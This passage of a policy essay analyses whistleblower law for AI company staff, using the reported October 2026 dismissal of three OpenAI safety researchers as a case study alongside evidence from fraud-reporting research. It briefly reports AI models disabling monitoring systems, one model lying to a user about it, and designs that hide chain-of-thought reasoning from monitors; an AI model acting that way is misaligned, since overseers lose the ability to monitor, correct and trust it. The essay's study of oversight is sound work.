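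How often the presumption of retaliation would be wrong depends on how many employees file reports because they expect to be dismissed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 employees each make one report in a year. The company dismisses 5% of its staff annually for ordinary reasons and also retaliates against 5% of those who report, always within 90 days. About 2.5 ordinary dismissals will fall within 90 days of a report (200 × 0.05 × 90/365), compared with ten cases of retaliation, so the presumption is right 80% of the time. If ten more employees file reports because they know they are about to be dismissed, it is right only 44% of the time.

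The employer's main defence is a record that predates the report. A company that had already documented poor work and set a date for dismissal can usually meet even the clear and convincing standard, but a young company that gives feedback only in conversation may struggle. Safety testers need a special rule, because they report so often that the 90-day presumption of retaliation would never lapse. The period could run from the tester's first report of a particular danger and not restart each time she repeats it.

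Large awards make weak claims more attractive. For the engineer who is paid half in equity, a 20% chance of winning one year's double back pay is worth about $111,000 if only cash counts and $223,000 if equity counts too, before legal costs. A worker who loses usually doesn't have to pay the company's lawyers, although the airline procedure allows a penalty of up to $1,000 for a frivolous or bad-faith complaint. Congress could reduce this incentive and still cover honest workers' losses by doubling cash pay and counting equity once. The engineer would then receive $835,500, one and a half times what she lost.

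The objection about security breaches is harder to answer. An employee who copies a model's training code and also warns a regulator about the model's dangers may say that the company dismissed her for the warning. If she took files she didn't need for her report, the company should be able to punish her for that, provided it would have punished anyone else who did the same. A company that tolerates leaks to friendly journalists but dismisses people for leaks to critics will find it hard to prove that it would have.

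A company can't be allowed to avoid the law by calling the report itself a leak. The most difficult cases are in between, such as an engineer who gives a regulator 50 documents when five would have been enough. SB 53 lets a company discipline an employee for "unrelated" conduct during a temporary order, but the extra 45 documents are related to her report. A statute could let the company suspend her access immediately, on full pay, while a judge examines the documents in private and decides whether she could reasonably have thought she needed them.

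## Applying the rules to the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say it punished them for their safety work. The case raises most of the questions a whistleblower law has to settle, including whether employees can safely talk to an outside evaluator.

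### How the dispute began

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read it to see what a model is trying to do. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging developers to keep this reasoning readable, and Wang was a co-author. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, describes the later dismissals.

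In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

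OpenAI had let METR investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face and had made Korbak the technical contact. METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak complained internally that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

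On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff questioned Wang, Korbak and Balesni, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

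The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them. They may have happened slightly earlier, since Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* says the Journal reported that OpenAI had already told its staff about them.

### What each side says

In its first statement, OpenAI said that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October the researchers replied in a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, denying that they were The Information's source. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise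 to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts.

OpenAI answered on 9 October, in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. It agreed that the whole industry needed to preserve monitoring and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", which it did not describe. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations. In the NPR report that KJZZ carried, OpenAI also said that the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator.

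The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons, none in writing. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, and Balesni says it told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had needed the access for recruiting and says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and, by her account, reported this immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so its objection is unclear.

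Both sides accept that Korbak worked with METR and that staff used Signal, which OpenAI says it had not approved. They dispute whether the researchers broke any rule that OpenAI enforced, and why OpenAI dismissed them. The public doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, or whether it found evidence that any of them revealed a secret. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters.

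Zvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. That record is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of what these three people did.

### Whether the warnings concerned a covered danger

A lawyer for the researchers would probably begin with what they said inside OpenAI, because the law protects internal warnings far more clearly than conversations with METR. A worker can win by showing that her employer dismissed her for an internal warning, even if the employer says it dismissed her for her Signal messages.

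Korbak says he warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and The Indian Express quotes him as saying he believes he lost his job because of it. Whether the federal bill would cover his warnings depends on how he worded them. A statement like "Companies should agree not to build models with hidden reasoning" is a policy proposal and probably not specific enough, whereas "Astra now hides so much of its reasoning that we could miss another break-out" describes a particular danger in a particular model.

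Later events make that second warning look reasonable. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems, and that Astra lied to the user about it in one of them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI's new monitors flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead when OpenAI replayed it. A court would still need to know what Korbak knew when he gave his warnings.

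SB 53's requirements would be harder to meet. Korbak and Balesni probably count as risk staff because they helped investigate the break-in, but it is less certain that Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, does. All three would need to have reasonably believed that the danger could be catastrophic or that OpenAI was breaking SB 53. Balesni has publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, but a general forecast doesn't show that one design decision creates a specific danger.

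California's general whistleblower statute may be more useful because the state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on these claims. But if the state's lawyers think that poor monitoring broke the law, an employee who thought so in August probably had reasonable cause, even if OpenAI eventually wins. It wouldn't matter that managers already knew about the problem, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that the statute also protects reports of wrongdoing the employer knows about. The argument is much stronger for poor monitoring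 of existing models than for a design that OpenAI might adopt later.

An earlier warning at OpenAI would have been easier to protect. Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals on 29 October. Their letter, citing the New York Times, says that two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the employees reported a specific danger to people who could fix it and got an inadequate response, which is almost exactly what the federal bill describes.

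Wang's clearest public warning was a petition she signed in July with nearly 1,400 other people, asking the US government to slow AI development. The petition is too general to be protected under SB 53 or the federal bill, but California also protects employees' political activity, and its 90-day presumption of retaliation could apply. The 90 days before 1 October began on 3 July, so the petition, which came after the mid-July break-in, falls within them. If Wang worked in California and OpenAI knew that she had signed, the company would have to give another reason for dismissing her. It has already given one, so she would have to show that it was a pretext. That would be difficult if other OpenAI signatories kept their jobs, especially since Altman endorsed the idea of pacing in September.

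### Whether METR was a protected recipient

Neither of California's laws protects an employee's report to an outside evaluator. Korbak would have a better argument under the federal bill, which covers reports to a person "working for the employer" who the employee reasonably believes can investigate misconduct. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate this incident, but it had also presented METR as independent, so a court might well decide that METR was not working for OpenAI. The argument is weaker still for Balesni's proposal, which was about industry policy and not the break-in.

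The amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose would not clearly solve this. They would protect METR's researchers if OpenAI punished them for going to a regulator, but they wouldn't protect OpenAI's own staff for going to METR. Korbak would therefore be unprotected for telling an evaluator something that the evaluator could safely report. Their proposed right to go public might also cover talking to an evaluator, since telling METR reveals less than telling a newspaper, but Korbak would still have to meet one of its conditions, such as reasonably believing that official channels would fail.

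Congress could fix this by protecting employees who give relevant information to an evaluator the company brings in to examine its systems or an incident. The company could still set the scope of the work in writing, but it couldn't use that scope to punish someone for answering the evaluator's questions truthfully.

Korbak's statement that talking to METR was his job wouldn't hurt him under California's general statute, and probably wouldn't under the federal bill. His role also helps him on the facts, because OpenAI can't plausibly object that he spoke to METR at all. It would have to show that he revealed something he shouldn't have or used a channel he knew was forbidden.

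### Sensitive details and disappearing messages

Removing secrets from a document weakens the employer's claim that the employee mishandled information, but it doesn't turn the document into a protected report, because protection still depends on what the report was about and who received it. The researchers' letter, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says that Balesni took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". If he also has a message authorising him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, OpenAI would struggle to call sending it a serious violation.

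People can reasonably disagree about whether he removed enough. Even without technical details, a proposal against hidden reasoning may reveal that a company is considering it, which rivals would like to know. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's article "confused", but he also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. A leak about such a design could therefore encourage the development that Balesni wanted to prevent.

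The disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove what the researchers shared. Korbak calls using them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and they protect conversations if someone steals a phone, but they also prevent a company from checking whether an employee gave away a secret. In a retaliation case this would probably hurt OpenAI more, because it would have to prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence. If OpenAI had a written rule against discussing confidential work in such messages, it could rely on its breach without knowing what the messages contained.

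The phone inspections raise a separate problem, because an employee who had contacted a regulator on the same phone would have reason to fear a leak inquiry. California generally forbids employers to demand access to employees' personal messages, but it makes an exception for messages reasonably relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A whistleblower law could bar companies from looking for messages to officials or lawyers, and let a neutral reviewer remove them before the company sees anything.

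### Whether OpenAI would have dismissed them anyway

If the researchers showed that a protected warning contributed to their dismissals, the outcome would depend largely on how OpenAI had treated other employees. Its investigators questioned more people than these three. If another employee had used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their job, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. If it had fired everyone who did so, including people with no record of criticism, its defence would be strong.

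OpenAI's promise on 9 October to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes could hurt it in Wang's case. If the company dismissed her over one email that she opened by accident and then reported, a jury might doubt that this was the real reason. But the investigation may have found something more serious, and OpenAI says it found more than the letter describes.

Courts often treat an employer's changing explanations as a sign of pretext, but OpenAI's have been vague more than contradictory. A company may say little in public to protect its employees' privacy. Zvi suggests that OpenAI may also have learned from dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner, because giving him an explicit reason made the company look worse. In a lawsuit, OpenAI would have to give specific reasons and hand over records of how it made the decision.

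Some evidence suggests that OpenAI tolerated open criticism. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. On the other hand, all three researchers had pushed for safety measures that could slow the company down or expose it to scrutiny, and OpenAI dismissed them at the same hour. A single leak inquiry could explain the timing just as well as a purge of critics.

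### Probable answers under each set of rules

The table assumes that the researchers' account is accurate and that OpenAI dismissed them for the act listed in each row. A protected worker would still lose her case if OpenAI proved that it would have dismissed her anyway.

| Act | Current California law | Federal bill as introduced | Bill with proposed amendments | Right to Warn principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
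| Korbak and Balesni warn managers that OpenAI can't monitor its models properly | Probably protected if they reasonably suspected lawbreaking; otherwise only if the danger could be catastrophic | Probably protected if they described a specific danger that OpenAI had not dealt with | Probably protected if the danger was specific, and easier to prove | Protected |
| Korbak discusses the break-in with METR | Probably not protected | Uncertain; depends on whether METR was "working for" OpenAI | Uncertain, with a possible further argument from the right to go public | Protected if he revealed no trade secrets |
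| Balesni sends Greenblatt his proposal | Probably not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected | Protected if he removed all trade secrets |
| Wang signs the petition | Probably protected as political activity | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Wang opens an executive's email by mistake | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The amendments would help most with the internal warnings. Korbak and Balesni would no longer have to show that OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately, and a 90-day presumption would cover anything they reported after early July. If OpenAI could prove that either of them gave Greenblatt details of Astra's design over Signal, it would probably win under every law in the table. The Right to Warn principles would not clearly protect that disclosure either, because such details could help a competitor copy the model.

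Only the California column describes rights the researchers have today. Even if Congress passed the federal bill, it would probably not apply to earlier dismissals. Press coverage in October mentioned no lawsuit by any of the three.

### The effect on work with outside evaluators

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns, and Wang worried that they would not tell auditors "what's really going on". These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company. Zvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals, which could reflect fear or legal caution. Even if OpenAI is telling the truth, the dismissals could plausibly discourage staff from speaking. Employees who don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal can't tell which of their own are safe, so the easiest way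 to protect themselves is to tell METR less.

OpenAI also has good reasons to control what outsiders learn. The Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company. Evaluators need broad access, and companies will be more willing to grant it if they can discipline employees who give away secrets that the evaluators don't need.

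The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but it had not done so by late October. OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI did, but it is closer to the truth for incidents that no outsider notices. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

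Anthropic announced a clearer arrangement in October. It agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, and told its employees to share information with them except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. The exception supports OpenAI's view that architectures are unusually sensitive. But Anthropic employees can read the rule before they speak to METR, and the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for this kind of clarity.

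Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI could make that promise and still say that the next person it dismissed had mishandled secrets. A more useful commitment would list the evaluators staff may speak to, the channels they may use and the information they must withhold, and would give anyone accused of a breach a written explanation. OpenAI's remaining researchers could demand this commitment together. Rules that can get people fired are working conditions, so the National Labor Relations Act would probably protect researchers who joined the demand and are not supervisors.

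## How to tell whether a protection works

A law protecting AI workers who speak up is meant to work in steps. An employee who notices a danger reports it, a competent person investigates, the company fixes any real problem, and the employee keeps her job. A failure at any step can make the others worthless.

The number of reports is the easiest thing to count, but a high number can mean either that a company has many hazards or that its staff report most of the hazards they notice. Suppose staff at one company notice 40 hazards in a year and report ten, while staff at another notice ten and report nine. The first company has slightly more reports, but its staff leave three-quarters of the hazards they notice unreported. If a new law led them to report 30 of the 40, the count would triple even though the company was no more dangerous than before.

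Research on ordinary companies suggests that a high number of internal reports can be a good sign. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page urging developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites a 2020 study from George Washington University of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. The reports may not be the cause, because a well-run firm may both welcome complaints and break fewer laws.

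A more useful measure would be the share of the hazards staff notice that they report. Outside reviewers could help estimate this, since employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, according to research cited in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. If reviewers interviewed staff and learned of 20 hazards, and staff had reported only eight of them, the estimated reporting rate would be 40%. The true rate would probably be lower, because frightened people hide things from reviewers too.

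### Thirty known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers to advise on the design of an AI whistleblower office. They drew cases since 1970 at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and press reports to answer 58 questions about it. When they couldn't determine an answer, they gave a range.

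| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Acted at least partly for moral reasons | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Helped their career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of them first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

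Thirty cases are too few for precise estimates. Even if they were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The sample is also biased, because such lists include only people whose reports became well known. The figure for anonymity is especially unreliable, since people who stay anonymous rarely become famous.

The sample also leaves out everyone who saw wrongdoing and said nothing, and those are the people a new law is supposed to reach. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 employees discover wrongdoing, and half would speak mainly for reasons of conscience and half mainly for money. Without a reward, 20% of the first group speak and 2% of the second. Conscience then moves 91% of the 110 people who come forward, and a researcher who studied only them might conclude that rewards don't matter, even though a reward could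 bring in hundreds of the employees who would speak mainly for money.

Beri and Baker recognise the problem and tried to reduce it by noting what they could find about colleagues who stayed silent, but they judged that information too sparse to release. AIWI's own review of six named AI and technology whistleblowers has the same weakness. AIWI found that all six raised the matter internally first, and that some change at the company followed in every case. The six could not have included someone who gave up after her employer quietly ignored her.

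Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay people a share of any penalty that results from their report, accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or a secure website, and advise people who aren't sure they have seen a violation. They also want it to have enough staff. They say the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and had a team of 30 to 50 employees to sift them, which is about 500 to 830 tips per employee.

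In the 30 cases, at least 40% of the whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act, which is a good reason to hire enough people to answer them. The argument for rewards relies mostly on other research, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

### Surveys of AI company staff

Surveys can reach employees who have never reported anything. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes an anonymous survey in which AI workers either didn't know how to report concerns or feared retaliation for reporting them. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another thought that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. The paper doesn't say how many people answered or how the organisers found them, so the answers show that these fears exist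 but not how common they are.

AIWI quotes the same remark about subtle consequences, so its evidence probably comes from the same survey and shouldn't be counted twice. It also interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and says a large share didn't know about their company's internal reporting system or didn't understand it. One former insider said managers would automatically be told if an employee took training on how to report. If that is true, even learning how to report carries some risk.

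AIWI has since designed a larger survey with Coventry University. Any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI can take it. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about who employs them. To keep out impostors, AIWI controls where people can enter the survey and asks trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published one yet.

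The results will need careful reading, because employees with a grievance may be more eager to answer than contented ones, and the most frightened may not answer at all. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. The invitation may also put off cautious people, because it says that the survey collects no metadata, but then says that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete it to detect fakes.

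Companies can make such research harder. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI says that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they would support internal whistleblower channels.

A regulator could get better evidence by running the same survey every year and requiring developers to pass the invitation to all staff. It could test SB 53 this way, because the law's protection for warnings about catastrophic danger covers only risk staff. If risk staff became more willing to report over several years and other engineers at the same companies did not, the law would be a plausible cause. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups do different work and talk to each other, but it would be much more informative than a single survey. A federal law that covered everyone would remove the comparison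 group, so the first survey should come before Congress acts.

### The claim that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud

Advocates often support AI whistleblower laws with a statistic about fraud. Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective" because they surface 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite Katyal, who wrote that nearly 40% of initial detections came from employee tips. Katyal cites a San Francisco Chronicle article from February 2017.

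The figures match the 2016 edition of a report that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes every two years. In that edition, tips uncovered 39.1% of frauds and internal audits uncovered 16.5%. The law review article, or a source it drew on, changed "tips" to "employee tips", but the 39.1% covers tips from anybody, including customers and suppliers. Employees provided only about half of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly 20% of the frauds.

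The latest edition gives a slightly higher figure. Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026) reports that tips led to the detection of 43% of the frauds, and ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) attributes 55% of tips to employees. Multiplying the two implies that employee tips led to the detection of about 24% of the frauds.

| Edition | Frauds detected through tips | Tips from employees | Frauds detected through employee tips |
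|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 39.1% | About half | About 20% |
| 2024 | 43% | 52% | About 22% |
| 2026 | 43% | 55% | About 24% |

Even by the corrected figure, employee tips alone uncovered more fraud cases than any method other than tips. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) reports that tips from all sources uncovered more than three times as many cases as the next most common method, which therefore accounted for no more than about 14%.

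Even the right percentage has two other limitations. The report counts only detected frauds, so if half of all frauds stay hidden, employee tips uncover about 12% of the total. It also doesn't measure the effect of legal protection. The 2,402 cases in the 2026 edition come from 143 countries and territories with very different laws, and the report doesn't show how many of the tips would have arrived without those laws.

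*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, a smaller share than in ACFE's cases. That was more than auditors or the SEC did, but no group accounted for more than a fifth, and journalists and industry regulators also uncovered many. These cases are closer to the AI problem than ACFE's because the accused were often the company's own leaders. They also suggest that employee warnings work best alongside a free press and competent regulators.

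### What happens when silencing contracts weaken

The best evidence on gagging clauses comes from laws that limited them. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied three states that stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. After the laws changed, reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers anonymously, became more negative in industries that relied heavily on such agreements, compared with other industries and states.

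This design is stronger than a collection of famous cases because it includes people who would otherwise have kept quiet and compares them with similar workers unaffected by the change. The study suggests that non-disclosure agreements suppress information even on an anonymous website, where a company would struggle to identify the author. It is therefore good support for banning these agreements instead of only making them unenforceable after someone has spoken.

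But a researcher who reveals that her company misreported a safety test risks far more than someone who writes a Glassdoor review, and a few colleagues could probably identify her. The study also measures what workers disclosed, and doesn't show that employers behaved better afterwards.

### Financial rewards

Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a private person who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of the money the government recovers. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

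A 2023 review by Wallmeier, which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but the evidence on whether rewards weaken moral motives was conflicting. In an experiment that Katyal describes, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked about 2,000 employees what they would do if their company overcharged the government on a construction contract. Feldman and Lobel concluded that rewards help when misconduct seems minor, but may be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already find it morally offensive. Many AI safety researchers already feel strongly about the dangers, so a reward might do less to bring them forward than to bring forward an engineer who has noticed a seemingly small lapse. However, the employees in the experiment were predicting their behaviour and had no job at stake.

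The SEC's reward programme, the best known, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. Few people who submit tips receive anything. The SEC paid 47 whistleblowers in a year when it received about 24,980 tips, though many of those awards were for tips from earlier years. In fiscal 2025 its awards fell steeply, to $60 million. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, partly attributes the fall to stricter scrutiny of claims. An employee deciding whether to risk her career can't assume that a programme will stay as generous as it has been.

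The same formula would work badly under current AI law. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so 10% to 30% of one penalty would be at most $100,000 to $300,000, less than a typical Anthropic engineer earns in a year. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI unless penalties are large, but no percentage would reward a warning about a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no penalty to share. To reward such warnings, a legislature would have to pay a fixed sum from public funds once investigators confirmed the hazard.

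Beri and Baker think people whose job already gives them reasons to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, may not need the same rewards as other whistleblowers. That may apply to safety testers too. A tester who could earn a large award by going to a regulator might be tempted to delay an internal report, so any scheme should pay no less to those who told their company first. This rule would also suit most whistleblowers, since by AIWI's account three-quarters of the people who had received SEC awards by 2021 had first tried to resolve the matter internally.

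### How the early Sarbanes-Oxley claims failed

A law can look strong and still help few people. When Congress protected corporate whistleblowers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, one legal scholar called it "the most important whistleblower protection law in the world". By 30 June 2010 the Labor Department had upheld 25 retaliation claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims*. It upheld none in fiscal 2006, 2007 or 2008.

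These figures are consistent with the complaint, which Gitau and colleagues repeat, that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. The usual explanation, that many claimants worked for private subsidiaries, is less well supported. The River Cities' Reader, reporting on the senators' letter, says only that the cases were "allegedly dismissed" on that ground, and nobody seems to have published a count of such dismissals.

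The success rate depends on what counts as success. If only upheld claims count, workers won 2.3% of the cases that the department decided. The department also wanted to count the 230 settlements it oversaw, which would raise the rate to 19% of all 1,321 cases. But lawyers told the Center for Public Integrity that a settlement might give a worker only a letter of recommendation or a small payment.

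Employers' lawyers said workers lost because their claims were weak. In one early case, an employee said her company had fired her for complaining about a ventilation hazard, a complaint that had nothing to do with fraud. Workers' lawyers blamed narrow readings of the law, a shortage of investigators and secrecy. One advocate compared the process to "boxing with a ghost" because the department often didn't show workers their employers' replies.

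Both explanations are probably partly right, but one case shows that a dismissed claim wasn't always a bad one. Amy Stroupe, a fraud investigator at the bank BB&T, uncovered a large property fraud that the bank's loans had helped to finance. The department rejected her claim that the bank had fired her for pursuing it too hard. On appeal, an administrative judge found that the bank had retaliated, and the two sides then settled, with BB&T denying wrongdoing. If she had lacked the money or patience to appeal, her claim would have remained one of the 1,066.

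Delay can also defeat a claim. John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing, brought his case under the aviation law whose procedure the federal AI bill borrows. Wilson and colleagues say the investigation took nearly four years, although the law allows 60 days, and that another three years passed before lawyers took his testimony. He died before the case ended. Unlike the AI bill, the aviation law gave him no right to go to federal court when the department was slow.

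Congress could learn from this by requiring the department to give a standard reason for every dismissal, such as a missed deadline, a worker the law didn't cover, a subject it didn't cover, or no evidence of retaliation. If half the AI claims failed because the worker was an outside evaluator, legislators would know within a year or two which definition to change. Congress didn't fix the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on subsidiaries until 2010.

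### From fraud to forecasts of AI risk

Most of this evidence concerns fraud. ACFE studies occupational fraud, which is fraud that an organisation's own people commit against it (Insurance Journal, *Report to the Nations*, 2018). The employer is the victim and usually wants to hear about it. In the report's 2026 edition, employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters. A developer whose next product depends on a risky model has much less reason to welcome a warning about it, so internal channels that work well for expense fraud may fail for safety warnings.

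Investigators can check an allegation of fraud against bank records, and afterwards almost everyone agrees on whether the fraud happened. But a forecast that a model will escape human control may stay in dispute for years. If the company drops the model and nothing bad happens, people will disagree about whether the warning worked or was never needed.

The evidence from fraud cases therefore applies fairly well to reports of fact, such as a report that a company made a false statement about a safety test, deleted a log or breached its published framework. These acts resemble fraud, and employees are often the first to see them. The evidence applies much less well to a researcher's judgement that a plan the company has described accurately is too dangerous, because success rates in fraud cases can't show how often such judgements are right.

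A regulator also cannot wait to see whether catastrophes become rarer. In the illustrative calculation of the stakes, protection averted one catastrophe in about 6,700 years, an effect too small to detect statistically. The practical alternative is to count smaller events that can be checked, such as a hole in a test environment that an employee reported and the company closed before a model escaped. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason. But a system that catches many small faults may still miss a rare large one.

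Response times also deserve more weight for AI than they usually get in studies of fraud. The typical fraud in ACFE's 2026 edition lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. If a report about an AI model takes a year to reach the right person, the company may have already released and replaced the model.

### What a regulator could publish

Ganz and Koch recommend that authorities regularly publish anonymised figures on how many cases they receive, how long the cases take and how they end, and ideally on what whistleblowers recover. Each figure can mislead on its own.

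| Measure | How it could mislead | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | A rise could mean more danger or more trust | The share that investigators confirmed, and survey results on hazards that staff kept quiet about |
| Response time | An office can acknowledge a report quickly and then ignore it | Time until a technical expert examined it, and until a decision |
| Outcomes | A "closed" case may be fixed or abandoned | Separate totals for dangers fixed, confirmed but not fixed, not confirmed, and outside the office's powers |
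| Retaliation claims | Few claims could mean little retaliation or little hope of winning | Reasons for dismissal, and whether settlements included money or reinstatement |
| Reporters who left their jobs | People leave for many reasons | The departure rate of similar colleagues who did not report |

Frontier AI has few companies and small safety teams, so detailed figures could expose the people who make reports. If a regulator announced that it had received one report about one developer in the spring, managers might guess who wrote it. The regulator could instead combine figures from several companies, publish them once a year and give small numbers only as ranges. It could still show the full figures in confidence to a legislative committee.

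From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed under the act. No official figures for the law's first year were available by early December 2026. The annual report doesn't have to include response times or outcomes, or cover reports that employees make only through their company's anonymous channel. Workers take retaliation claims under SB 53 straight to court, so no agency automatically learns how many they file or win.

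The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to send the European Commission yearly figures on reports received, investigations opened and their outcomes, where central authorities have them. Each authority could also easily publish how often it meets the Directive's deadlines for acknowledging reports and giving feedback.

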